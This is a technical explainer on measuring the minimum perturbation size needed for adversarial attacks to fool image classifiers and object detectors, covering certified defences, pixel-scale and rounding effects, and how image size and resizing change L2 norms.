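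The best L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 had an optimality of 93%. Weak attacks were hard to spot from their success rates. A one-step attack fooled the classifiers on 97.6% of images when its perturbation could be any size, but its optimality was only 38%. Optimality could also differ widely between two versions of the same algorithm. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one library's version of an attack called APGD scored 95.9%, while the code from APGD's inventors scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two versions used different loss functions by default.

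An attack that scores 100% may not have found the true minimum, because the combined curve is only an upper bound. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together. Adding a different kind of attack to the pool is therefore likely to tighten the bound more than adding another variant.

### Many boxes for one object

To hide an object from a detector, an attack must defeat every candidate box on it, whereas a classifier has a single margin. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) formulate the problem as minimising the difference between the original and altered images while pushing class confidence below the threshold. Their algorithm doesn't fully solve this problem; it adds changes inside the detected boxes until the boxes are gone or the attack reaches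 a preset distortion or success rate. They also measure distortion by the correlation between the two images, which stays perfect if every pixel value rises by the same amount, so low distortion doesn't guarantee a small L2 norm.

Suppose two boxes cover a person, and pushing either box's score below the detection threshold takes a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.2. If the same pixel changes lower both scores equally, a norm of 1.2 is enough to hide the person. If the changes that lower one score are at right angles to those that lower the other, hiding the person takes √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.7. It takes more if lowering one score raises the other. Boxes on the same object probably respond to similar changes, so the required norm would be near 1.2.

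A version of FMN for detectors could use the highest score among these boxes, minus the threshold, as its margin. But each step would then depend on only one box, and the search might alternate between boxes and make little progress. Penalising all the remaining boxes at once avoids this, but may waste effort on boxes that are about to disappear anyway. The search also has to check the detector's final output, because a box that covered a neighbouring object can shift onto this one.

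*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) deals with an extreme form of this problem. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an attack on a 2,048 × 1,024 street scene has to meet about two million conditions. The paper looks for the perturbation with the smallest L-infinity norm that makes at least 99% of the labels wrong. Its attack gives each pixel its own penalty weight and adjusts the weights during the search. It also gradually drops the conditions for up to 1% of the pixels, those whose labels are hardest to change, because forcing them to change could enlarge the whole perturbation.

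They compared their attack with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which its inventors designed for both detectors and segmentation networks. DAG adds up steps until enough labels are wrong and then stops, much like the search by Biton and colleagues. These are the results for one network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with norms in grey levels:

| Attack | Median L-infinity norm | Mean |
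|---|---|---|
| DAG, step size 0.003 | 6.30 | 7.51 |
| DAG, step size 0.001 | 5.95 | 9.39 |
| Rony and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Cutting DAG's step size to a third lowered its median by only 6%. The mean rose because DAG ran out of iterations on some images when it took smaller steps, and Rony and colleagues counted each of those failures as a norm of 255. A different algorithm found a median about 25 times smaller, so the small drop in DAG's median did not mean that it was near the minimum. Likewise, even if the budgets of Biton and colleagues had levelled off at small step sizes, they might still have been far above d*.

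An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so saving an image perturbed by the median of 0.24 grey levels would round every change away. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they tested produces valid 8-bit images. The smallest perturbation that survives saving can be much larger than d*, and papers should specify which of the two their reported budget estimates.

### Bounds from below

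Better attacks can only lower the upper bound on the smallest budget that would work. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a certain norm can hide the object. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced what they believe was the first certified defence for object detectors.

Median smoothing turns an existing detector into a new one. It makes 2,000 copies of the image and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25 to every pixel value in each copy. A separate network removes most of the noise, the detector processes each copy, and the method takes the median of each box coordinate over all the copies. The class label counts as one more coordinate.

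An attack on the smoothed detector moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how far the median can shift. After any perturbation with an L2 norm below ε, the median must lie between two percentiles of the values from the original image:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36, so ε/σ = 1.44 and the percentiles are the 7.5th and the 92.5th. If the left edge of a box lies between pixels 96 and 108 in the middle 85% of the noisy copies, no perturbation below 0.36 can move the smoothed edge outside that range.

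The same rule covers disappearance, because the method records a missing box as an infinite coordinate. If a box is missing from more than 7.5% of the copies, the upper percentile is infinite and the method cannot guarantee that the box will still be detected. Chiang and colleagues required 99.999% confidence in each bound, and allowing for sampling error raises the share of copies that must contain the box from 92.5% to about 95%.

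Turning the rule around gives a certified radius for each object. If the detector finds the object in a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, the smoothed detector keeps it at every norm below σΦ⁻¹(p). *RRISE* (2026) gives the same formula for image classifiers. With σ = 0.25:

| Share of noisy copies with the object | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.17 |
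| 90% | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.58 |

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the detector finds the object in all 2,000, we can conclude with 99.999% confidence only that p is at least 99.4%, which gives a radius of about 0.63. The radius would be no larger for an object that takes a perturbation of norm 5 to hide. Stronger noise would raise this limit, but the detector would also find fewer objects.

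Detectors add a complication that classifiers don't have, because they output a list of boxes. If one box drops out, every later box can move up a place, so the median mixes coordinates from different objects. Chiang and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping boxes by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, and sorting each group by location. This raised the certified accuracy to 4.2%, from 1.2% when all the boxes were sorted by score in one list.

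That 4.2% is the guaranteed minimum average precision under any attack with a norm below 0.36, measured on 5,000 COCO images. A box counts only if, in the worst case, it keeps its label and overlaps the true box with an IoU above 0.5. Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's average precision on clean images from 48.7% to 32%, and the guarantee covered only a small part of that 32%. For smoothed Faster R-CNN, the guaranteed minimum was 1.5%.

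### How wide the gap is

Chiang and colleagues also attacked their smoothed detector with DAG at the same limit, and recall fell by only 1.1%. The certificate allows for the loss of nearly seven-eighths of the detector's average precision. Recall and average precision are different scores, so the two figures don't exactly bracket the worst-case damage, but the gap between them is clearly very large.

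They concluded that their bound is probably loose, and two features of the method support this. The percentile rule has to hold for every possible function, including ones that behave nothing like a trained detector. The method also bounds each coordinate separately and then assumes that all four edges of a box take their worst values at once, which a single perturbation may not be able to cause.

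But some of the gap could come from the attack, which was also weak. It took 20 steps and estimated each direction from five noisy copies, and DAG performed poorly in later tests by Rony and colleagues. A stronger attack would take a lot of compute, because one exact query to the smoothed detector takes 2,000 runs of YOLOv3. A search with 1,000 such queries would need two million runs for a single image.

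A certificate and an attack give lower and upper bounds on d* only if both concern the same detector. The radius of 0.36 applies to smoothed YOLOv3, so it gives no lower bound for the ordinary YOLOv3 that Biton and colleagues attacked. If the smoothed detector has a certified radius of 0.5 for a pedestrian and an attack on it hides the pedestrian at 2.6, then d* lies between 0.5 and 2.6. For a whole test set, the true evasion curve lies between the attack's curve and a curve showing the share of objects without a certificate as large as each norm.

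Recent work on smoothing, mostly for classifiers, has tried to narrow this gap and reduce the computation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives tighter certificates from how quickly a classifier's output can change near a given image. The original work on classifiers used up to 100,000 samples per image, which took more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. To reduce this sampling, *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result, then calibrates the predictions so that the radii hold with high probability.

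Certified defences have progressed more slowly for detectors. Lébé and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these defences were still at an early stage, which they attributed to the matching of boxes by IoU, non-maximum suppression and the prediction of box coordinates. Their own Lipschitz-constrained detectors come without certificates.

Formal verification calculates what a network can output for every perturbed image in a given set, rather than for a random sample. *VerifIoU* (2024) uses it to bound the lowest overlap between a predicted box and the true one, including for a network that locates runways in aerial images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a test closer to evasion, in which the verifier must prove that at least one box for the object still scores above the threshold under any perturbation within a given limit.

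A proof that no attack works within one limit, together with a successful attack at a slightly larger one, would give the minimum almost exactly. So far this test uses a much-reduced version of YOLOv2 that takes 52 × 52 pixel images and produces 845 candidate boxes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists 72 problems for its YOLO benchmark, with an average of five minutes for each. The 416 × 416 images that Biton and colleagues gave to YOLOv3 have 64 times as many pixel values as the images in this test.

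## What changes when pixels run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255?

An image file normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on this scale is a grey level. Most neural network software divides the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The picture stays the same, but the L2 norm of any change to it is 255 times smaller.

This follows from the definition of the norm. Multiplying every pixel value by a positive number c also multiplies every change δᵢ by c, and the c comes out of the square root:

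√((cδ₁)² + … + (cδ_N)²) = c √(δ₁² + … + δ_N²)

Adding a constant to every pixel value doesn't change the L2 norm of the perturbation, because the constant cancels when we subtract the original image from the altered one. For example, some detectors use values from −1 to 1, which we get by doubling the 0 to 1 values and subtracting 1. This doubles the norm, just as doubling the values alone would.

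Many networks also standardise the image: they subtract the mean of each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation. The usual figures come from ImageNet. On the 0 to 1 scale, its standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue, and dividing by roughly 0.226 multiplies the norm by about 4.4. The same perturbation can therefore have any of these norms:

| Pixel scale | L2 norm |
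|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| −1 to 1 | 2.0 |
| Standardised with the ImageNet figures | about 4.4 |
| 0 to 255 | 255 |

The L2 and L-infinity norms of a perturbation are both 255 times larger on the 0 to 255 scale than on the 0 to 1 scale. Mean squared error grows by the square of that factor, so it is 65,025 times larger.

### Two scales in one paper

Biton and colleagues plot their main comparison on the 0 to 1 scale and their step-size experiment on the 0 to 255 scale, so a norm of 204 in the step-size plot equals 0.8 in the main one. The captions give the scales, but anyone who compared only the axes would think the budgets in the step-size experiment were hundreds of times larger.

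Dividing by 255 puts the two plots in the same units, but they also use different random samples of images. They share one condition, the timing-based search with a step size of 0.5. If both plots show the same kind of summary, its two curves should roughly agree after conversion. A large gap would suggest some other difference between the experiments, such as the image size at which the team computed the norm.

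The conversion also gives a minimum number of updates for the search. If the search works on the 0 to 255 scale, as seems likely, each update has a norm of 0.5 grey levels, so n updates can't add up to a norm above 0.5n. An object hidden at a norm of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale (255 grey levels) took at least 510 updates. At a little over 20 queries per update, that is more than 10,000 queries. The true number is probably much higher, because the updates don't all point in the same direction.

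Differences in scale can be even more misleading between papers. Winter and colleagues compute their norms on the 0 to 255 scale, and the averages for the attacks in their benchmark run from 4,224 to 20,282. Lébé and colleagues use the 0 to 1 scale and attack their detectors with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. Dividing the benchmark's averages by 255 converts them to the 0 to 1 scale, where they run from 16.6 to 79.5. They are still several times larger than Lébé and colleagues' limits, but not thousands of times larger. The attacks, image sizes and goals also differ, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about which detectors are more robust.

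If a paper doesn't give its pixel scale, readers can sometimes infer it from the reported norms. On the 0 to 1 scale, the L2 norm of a perturbation to an image with N values can't exceed √N, which is about 720 for a 416 × 416 colour image. A larger L2 norm, or an L-infinity norm above 1, means the paper used another scale.

In the benchmark, Winter and colleagues ran Phantom Sponges, an attack that floods a detector with false boxes, with its L2 setting at 70, and measured an average norm of 9,746. The setting almost certainly refers to the 0 to 1 scale, because the measured norm is 38 on that scale but 139 times the setting on the 0 to 255 scale. Clipping and resizing could explain why the norm is 38 rather than 70.

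### Conversions that can change a ranking

Multiplying every pixel value by the same factor is harmless as long as the reader knows the factor. It only rescales the horizontal axis of the evasion curve, so an attack that needs twice the norm of another on the 0 to 1 scale also needs twice the norm on the 0 to 255 scale.

Other conversions scale some changes more than others, which can reverse the ranking of two perturbations by L2 size. For example, such a conversion could reverse the ranking of perturbation P, which raises one red value from 0.10 to 0.20, and perturbation Q, which raises one green value from 0.80 to 0.899.

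| Measured on | P | Q | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 scale | 0.100 | 0.099 | P |
| 0 to 255 scale | 25.5 | 25.2 | P |
| Values standardised with the ImageNet figures | 0.437 | 0.442 | Q |
| Light intensity | 0.023 | 0.179 | Q |
| Brightness only | 0.030 | 0.058 | Q |

Standardisation reverses the order because it divides red by a slightly larger number than green. The largest of the three standard deviations is only 2.2% above the smallest, so standardisation can change the ratio of two norms by at most 2.2%, and only attacks whose norms were already that close can swap places.

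The last two rows show much bigger effects. Image files store approximately the 1/2.2 power of light intensity, a conversion known as gamma, which gives dark tones more of the available grey levels. Converting back to intensity shrinks changes in dark areas and enlarges changes in bright ones, so Q becomes almost eight times as large as P. Brightness is a weighted sum of about 30% red, 59% green and 11% blue. A norm computed on brightness alone would weight a change to a green value about five times as heavily as the same change to a blue one, and would be zero for a change of colour that left the brightness the same.

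It is also risky to stretch each image so that its darkest value becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1, as some software does. In a foggy photograph whose values run from 0.4 to 0.6, this increases the norm of a perturbation from 1 to 5. In a photograph that already uses the whole range, a perturbation of norm 2 stays at 2. The foggy photograph then seems to need the larger perturbation, although the attack changed it half as much. If the perturbation also changes the darkest or brightest value, the software stretches the altered image differently from the original, so even pixels the attack never touched will differ.

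### What the detector receives

Detector software often rescales an image after receiving it, so the norm also depends on where in the process one measures it. According to PyTorch's documentation, images for the SSD300 detector in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, should be on the 0 to 1 scale. The detector then standardises them. In Debian's copy of this code, the standardising step stops with an error if the image contains integers instead of floating-point numbers, but it doesn't check the range, so a floating-point image that runs from 0 to 255 would not trigger the error.

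SSD detectors in torchvision divide pixel values by the ImageNet standard deviations by default. The ready-made SSD300 replaces each of these with 1/255 to undo the earlier scaling to 0 to 1, according to a comment in the code. The same change to an image therefore has a norm 58 times larger at the first layer of SSD300 than at that of an SSD with the default settings.

Detectron2, a detection toolkit from Meta, keeps pixels on the 0 to 255 scale by default. It subtracts the ImageNet means but divides by 1 instead of by the standard deviations, because some older pretrained models already include the standard deviations in their first-layer weights. It also orders the channels blue, green, red, which doesn't affect the norm unless someone pairs the standard deviations with the wrong channels.

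MMDetection, the framework that Winter and colleagues used, sets the scale separately for each model. Its standard configuration for YOLOv3 divides by 255, the one for Faster R-CNN uses the ImageNet figures, and the one for YOLOX leaves the values between 0 and 255. The YOLO models from Ultralytics divide by 255 and subtract no mean. Leaving aside any resizing, an image change with a norm of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale arrives at the first layer with these norms:

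| Detector | Norm at the first layer |
|---|---|
| Ultralytics YOLO | 1 |
| MMDetection, YOLOv3 | 1 |
| MMDetection, Faster R-CNN | about 4.4 |
| torchvision, SSD with default settings | about 4.4 |
| torchvision, SSD300 | 255 |
| MMDetection, YOLOX | 255 |
| Detectron2 with default settings | 255 |

None of these choices makes a detector more or less robust by itself, because the network learns weights to suit its input scale. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Why rescale to [0,1] before normalizing images?*, one participant points out that rescaling is unnecessary if the means and standard deviations are on the 0 to 255 scale. They believe the habit "grew organically" because a common loading function already converts images to the 0 to 1 scale.

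Norms from different detectors are comparable only if researchers measure them on the image before any of this processing. Winter and colleagues do this, so they can put seven differently configured detectors in one benchmark.

Users following older PyTorch documentation standardise images themselves before passing them to a pretrained classifier. An attack written for such a classifier may work directly on the standardised values and report norms about 4.4 times too large for the 0 to 1 scale. If the same code passes its images to a torchvision detector, the detector standardises them a second time.

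The attack libraries Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox let the user set the lowest and highest pixel values. Both can also standardise the image inside the model, so that the attack works in the image's original pixel units. Torchattacks expects pixel values from 0 to 1.

Scaling also matters for a detector such as LipSSD, which is designed to limit how much its classification scores can change for a given L2 change in its input. If software multiplies the pixel values by 4.4 before they reach the network, the same change to the image can change the scores 4.4 times as much.

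### Attack settings that depend on the scale

Biton and colleagues used a step size of 0.5, which is an L2 norm of half a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale. On the 0 to 1 scale, the same setting would mean 127.5 grey levels. Each update would be 255 times as long as the original, so the search could badly overshoot the point at which an object disappears.

Their search radius, 25, limits how far each random variation can move a single pixel value. On the 0 to 1 scale, the radius would have to be 25/255, or about 0.098. If it stayed at 25, noise would hide the picture, and the detector's responses would give no information about the object.

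The radius and the step size are not directly comparable even on the same pixel scale, because the radius applies to each value and the step size to the L2 norm of the whole image's update. For a 416 × 416 image, a random variation with a radius of 25 has an L2 norm of about 10,400 grey levels. An update with a step size of 0.5 has an L2 norm of 0.5, so the variation is 20,800 times as large, although the two settings differ only by a factor of 50.

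Fixed limits need converting too. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes an L-infinity limit of 8 as common for colours that run from 0 to 255, which is equivalent to about 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale. An attack that kept the limit at 8 after the change of scale could turn any image into any other.

Attacks also clip pixel values to the valid range, and the wrong limits can make an attack appear to succeed when it hasn't. Clipping a 0 to 255 image to the range 0 to 1 turns nearly every value into 1, which is almost black, so the object disappears. Clipping a 0 to 1 image to the range 0 to 255 lets values rise far above white, so the attack may hide an object using values that no image file can store. Standardised images need separate limits for each channel. With the ImageNet means and standard deviations, red runs from −2.12 to 2.25 and blue from −1.80 to 2.64.

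Settings that express a proportion need no conversion. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack raises or lowers its limit by a percentage, which has the same effect on every scale. Its first estimate of the limit also adjusts automatically, because the classifier's margin changes 255 times more slowly per unit of norm on the 0 to 255 scale, so the estimated distance is 255 times larger. Carlini and Wagner's penalty constant must be converted because it weighs the size of the perturbation, which depends on the pixel scale, against scores that don't.

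### Rounding to whole grey levels

Saving an altered image rounds every value to a whole grey level. The original values are already whole levels, so any change of less than half a level disappears.

When the changes span several grey levels, the rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The average squared error is then 1/12. A 416 × 416 colour image has 519,168 values, so the norm of the rounding error is:

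√(519,168 / 12) = 208 grey levels

This is 0.82 on the 0 to 1 scale. For any square colour image, the figure in grey levels is half the side length.

Rounding can make the perturbation larger or smaller. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) predicts the outcome for a perturbation that points in a random direction. If the changes are large compared with a grey level, the rounding error acts as extra noise and raises the norm. If they are small, most of them round to zero and the norm falls. Applying this model to a 416 × 416 colour image gives the following figures, with norms on the 0 to 1 scale:

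| Norm before rounding | Values that still differ | Norm after rounding | Distance kept in the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.19 | 8% |
| 1 | 16% | 1.12 | 83% |
| 2 | 48% | 2.16 | 100% |
| 5 | 78% | 5.07 | 100% |

The last column shows how far the rounded perturbation still moves the image in the attack's original direction. At a norm of 0.5, rounding removes nearly all of that movement. At a norm of 1, rounding makes the perturbation 12% larger, but it moves the image only 83% as far in that direction. Real perturbations are often concentrated on the object, which makes the individual changes larger and more likely to survive rounding.

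Minimum-norm attacks are especially vulnerable to rounding because their perturbations are barely large enough to work, and losing even a little can let the detector find the object again. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner observe that rounding rarely affects a cruder attack that changes pixel values by 10% of their range, or about 25 grey levels. Their own perturbations were much smaller, so they rounded every image before counting successes and suggested repairing failures by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

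*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that many papers measure minimal perturbations on rounded images, but that some don't mention rounding. It warns that rounding an adversarial image can make a fooled classifier correct again. Floating-point image formats would avoid the problem, but they are rare outside specialist fields.

The search by Biton and colleagues must keep fractions of grey levels while it runs. An update of norm 0.5 spread over 519,168 values changes a typical value by 0.0007 levels, so if the search rounded the image after every update, it would never leave the starting point. Their published algorithm has no rounding step at the end either. The reported norms were therefore probably measured on images with fractional values, and the detector might find some of the hidden objects again once the image was rounded to whole levels and saved.

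### Better ways to round

Rounding each value to the nearest whole number keeps the error small but ignores the effect on the detector. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) instead chooses among whole-number changes. In the simplest version, each value can be rounded up or down, so a change of 2.3 levels becomes 2 or 3. An image with n values then has 2ⁿ possible rounded versions, and the task is to find a good one.

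*DMS* (2024) uses the model's gradient to decide whether to round a value up or down. If the attack produces 120.3 and a higher value helps the attack, the method rounds up to 121, although 120 is closer.

Rounding this way gives the rounding error a larger L2 norm. If every value moves to the next whole number in the direction that helps the attack, the error ranges from 0 to 1 level, and its average square rises from 1/12 to 1/3. For a 416 × 416 colour image, the norm doubles from 208 to 416. The extra error helps the attack, unlike the random error of ordinary rounding, but it still counts towards the evasion budget.

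### The smallest budget for a saved image

Restricting pixels to whole grey levels also limits how many values a perturbation can change. Each changed value differs by at least one level, so it adds at least 1 to the sum of squares. An L2 norm of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale equals 255 on the 0 to 255 scale, so it allows changes to at most 255² = 65,025 values, or 12.5% of the values in a 416 × 416 colour image.

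The limit is much tighter for the runway and driving images that Lébé and colleagues attacked, which measure 1024 × 1024 pixels. With an L2 limit of 1, a saved image could differ from the original in at most 2% of its values. If the perturbation were spread evenly over the image, it would change each value by only 0.14 levels, and rounding would remove it when the image was saved. Their definition of an attack requires values between 0 and 1 but allows them to fall between whole grey levels. The accuracy they measured at this limit therefore applies to a detector that receives the altered values directly. An attacker who had to supply an image file might do less damage.

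A certificate holds unchanged for saved images, because if no perturbation below 0.36 can hide an object, no rounded perturbation below 0.36 can hide it either. The norm of a successful attack is an upper bound for saved images only if the object stays hidden after rounding.

The most reliable procedure is to save the altered image in a format that preserves every value, such as PNG, load it again, run the detector on it and compute the norm from the original and saved files. JPEG is unsuitable because its compression changes the values further. Software that stores values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 may be unable to represent negative differences, so 100 − 103 wraps around to 253 and adds 64,009 to the sum of squares instead of 9. Converting both images to floating-point numbers before subtracting avoids this error.

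## How do image size and resizing change the budget?

Doubling an image's width and height doubles the L2 norm of a perturbation in it, even if the picture looks the same on the screen. Suppose software enlarges both the image and the perturbation by a factor s in each dimension, copying each pixel into an s × s block. Every squared change then appears s² times in the sum, so the norm grows by a factor of √(s²) = s. In the four-value example with a norm of 0.09, doubling the width and height raises the sum of squares from 0.0081 to 0.0324, and the norm becomes 0.18.

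Most software enlarges images by interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. The norm of a smooth perturbation is still multiplied by about s, but blending partly cancels changes that differ from one pixel to the next. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. If the changes are random and independent, a large bilinear enlargement multiplies the norm by only about two-thirds of s.

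A norm of 1.0 on the 0 to 1 scale therefore means a different typical change per value at each image size:

| Image size | Pixel values N | Typical change per value at a norm of 1.0 (grey levels) | Norm if every value changes by one grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 30,000 | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| 300 × 300 | 270,000 | 0.49 | 2.04 |
| 416 × 416 | 519,168 | 0.35 | 2.83 |
| 640 × 640 | 1,228,800 | 0.23 | 4.35 |
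| 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 | 0.14 | 6.96 |

Lébé and colleagues used an L2 limit of 3, which allows a typical change of 1.47 grey levels on a 300 × 300 image but only 0.43 on their 1024 × 1024 driving scenes.

### Small objects enlarged before an attack

Crop size can affect the budget even within one experiment if the researchers crop objects out of photographs and enlarge them. When Biton and colleagues profiled YOLOv3's running time, they cropped each object with a margin of 20 pixels on every side. A bird that fills a 60 × 60 box would give a 100 × 100 crop, and resizing it to 416 × 416 for the attack would make each side 4.16 times as long. A person in a 376 × 376 box would give a crop that is already 416 × 416.

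Suppose the attack hides the bird at a norm of 2.0 and the person at 1.5, both measured at 416 × 416. At the scale of the original photograph, a smooth perturbation of the bird would have a norm of about 2.0 / 4.16 = 0.48, while the person's would still be 1.5. The person is therefore easier to hide when the norm is measured at 416 × 416, but the bird is easier to hide when it is measured at the original scale. Each object has its own conversion factor, so converting a whole evasion curve from one size to the other would require the size of every crop.

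For crops that aren't square, the more general factor is √(N₂/N₁), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of pixel values before and after resizing. Stretching a 100 × 300 crop to 416 × 416 multiplies the norm of a smooth perturbation by about 2.4.

### Three ways to correct for size

The simplest correction is the RMS change, the typical change per value in the table above. Another is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the RMS change in decibels relative to the largest possible pixel value, MAX. Winter and colleagues note that some attacks on detectors keep the PSNR above a chosen threshold. A third option divides the perturbation's norm by the norm of the original image x. Each can be converted back to L2:

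| Measure | Formula | L2 norm from the measure |
|---|---|---|
| RMS change | R = ‖δ‖₂ / √N | R√N |
| PSNR, in decibels | P = 20 log₁₀(MAX × √N / ‖δ‖₂) | MAX × √N × 10^(−P/20) |
| Relative norm | r = ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ | r‖x‖₂ |

A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0 gives a PSNR of 57.2 decibels at 416 × 416 and 60.9 at 640 × 640. A higher PSNR means a smaller change per value, and halving the perturbation adds about 6 decibels. If the image's values have a root mean square of 0.5, the perturbation's norm is 0.28% of the image's norm at 416 × 416 and 0.18% at 640 × 640.

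These conversions hold for individual images but not for averages over images. At 416 × 416, perturbations with norms of 1 and 4 have PSNRs of 57.2 and 45.1 decibels. The average PSNR, 51.1 decibels, corresponds to a norm of 2.0, but the average norm is 2.5. Averaging decibels gives the geometric mean of the norms, which is less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a few very large perturbations.

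The RMS change also depends on how much untouched background the image includes. If the bird's perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.48 on its 100 × 100 crop, its RMS change is 0.71 grey levels. Pasting the crop back into a 640 × 480 photograph reduces the RMS change over the whole picture to 0.13 grey levels, although the bird looks the same. The L2 norm is still 0.48, because unchanged pixels add nothing to it.

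The relative norm depends on brightness. The same perturbation has a relative norm five times larger in a night scene with a root mean square pixel value of 0.1 than in the image above. Shifting the pixel scale also changes the relative norm. For example, a plain mid-grey image has a norm of zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

Some papers seem to correct for size without mentioning it. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues report that their attack AFOG, used against the detector DETR, has an average L2 norm of 0.032 and changes 97% of pixels, with an average change of 0.017 on the 0 to 1 scale. The RMS change can't be smaller than the average absolute change, so the uncorrected L2 norm on a 640 × 480 RGB image would be at least 0.017 × √(640 × 480 × 3), or about 16.

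The reported 0.032 is close to what one would expect for the three colour values of a single pixel, but Yahn and colleagues don't give a formula. On YOLOv3, they report L2 norms of 0.013 for AFOG and 0.083 for an older attack, TOG. Both attacks had an L-infinity limit of 0.031, so the L2 norm of one pixel's change can't exceed 0.031 × √3 ≈ 0.054. TOG's 0.083 must therefore have been calculated some other way, and the two figures may not be comparable.

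### Adding up small changes over more pixels

Dividing by √N would make budgets comparable if hiding an object took the same typical change per value at every image size. One theoretical reason to doubt this is that a network combines information from many pixels, and an attacker can choose the changes so that their effects add up.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains the effect with a network whose single output is a weighted sum of all N pixel values. Networks usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√N, which keeps the output from growing with the number of inputs. The weights' L2 norm is therefore about √(N × 1/N) = 1, regardless of image size.

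The most efficient perturbation changes each value in proportion to its weight. If its L2 norm is ε, it changes the output by ε times the norm of the weights, or about ε, so the L2 norm needed for a given change in the output is the same at every image size. But if the attacker changes each of the N values by the same small amount e, in whichever direction is harmful, the output changes by about N × e/√N = e√N, so larger images are more vulnerable to the same change per value.

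The paper proves the same scaling for a wide class of deep networks at the start of training. If it also held for a trained detector, the L2 norm would need no correction for size. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian at a norm of 2.0 in a 416 × 416 image. The two views predict different budgets for larger versions of the image:

| Image size | L2 norm if the change per value stays constant | L2 norm if effects add up as in the theory | Change per value in the second case (grey levels) |
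|---|---|---|---|
| 416 × 416 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 640 × 640 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.29 |

To test the theory on trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. They trained separate classifiers for each size, with similar structures and equal numbers of parameters. The classifiers were equally accurate on clean images at all four sizes, but their total sensitivity to small changes grew in proportion to √N, which made them more vulnerable to a fixed change per value. The larger images contained no new information, so the extra vulnerability came from the networks.

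Training on attacked images weakened this dependence on size. Strong enough training nearly eliminated it, but accuracy on clean images then began to fall. The team also shrank 256 × 256 ImageNet photographs instead of enlarging small ones. Vulnerability again depended on size, but training on attacked images balanced accuracy and robustness better at full resolution than on the shrunken copies. Higher resolution can therefore help a network that learns to use it.

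It is unclear how far this applies to detectors. The proofs cover networks with random weights and exclude those with residual connections (shortcuts that let information skip layers), such as YOLOv3. The experiments used classifiers, whose whole input shows one object. A detector's score for a pedestrian probably depends mostly on the pedestrian and its surroundings, so adding distant background would give an attacker few useful pixels, while enlarging the pedestrian might give many more. The number of pixels on the object may therefore matter more than N, but none of the three corrections uses that number.

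*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps the image size fixed at 224 × 224 and varies the number of independent directions in which an attacker can change the image. Enlarging a perturbation does not necessarily add independent directions. If an attacker enlarges a 32 × 32 perturbation to 256 × 256 by copying pixels, it has 64 times as many values, but still only 3,072 can vary independently.

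### On the original file or on the network's input

Many detectors resize every image before the network processes it. The perturbation then has two L2 norms, one in the image file and one in the network's input. Their ratio depends on the resizing method as well as on the two sizes.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much the resizing method matters for an ImageNet classifier that takes 224 × 224 images. They computed every norm on the original image, before any resizing or cropping. One set of attacks ignored this first step and another took it into account. These are the average L2 norms for HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the classifier's labels:

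| Step before the classifier | Attack ignores the step | Attack accounts for the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1024 × 1024, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1024 × 1024, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Shrink from 1024 × 1024, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |

The norms in the first column are larger because they include changes to pixels that never reach the classifier. Cropping removes the edges of the image. If the attack spreads its changes evenly, the norm should rise by a factor of 256/224 = 1.14, and the measured factor was 1.17. Nearest-neighbour shrinking keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, here about 95% of the image. By the same reasoning, the norm should rise by a factor of 1024/224 = 4.57, and the measured factor was 4.58.

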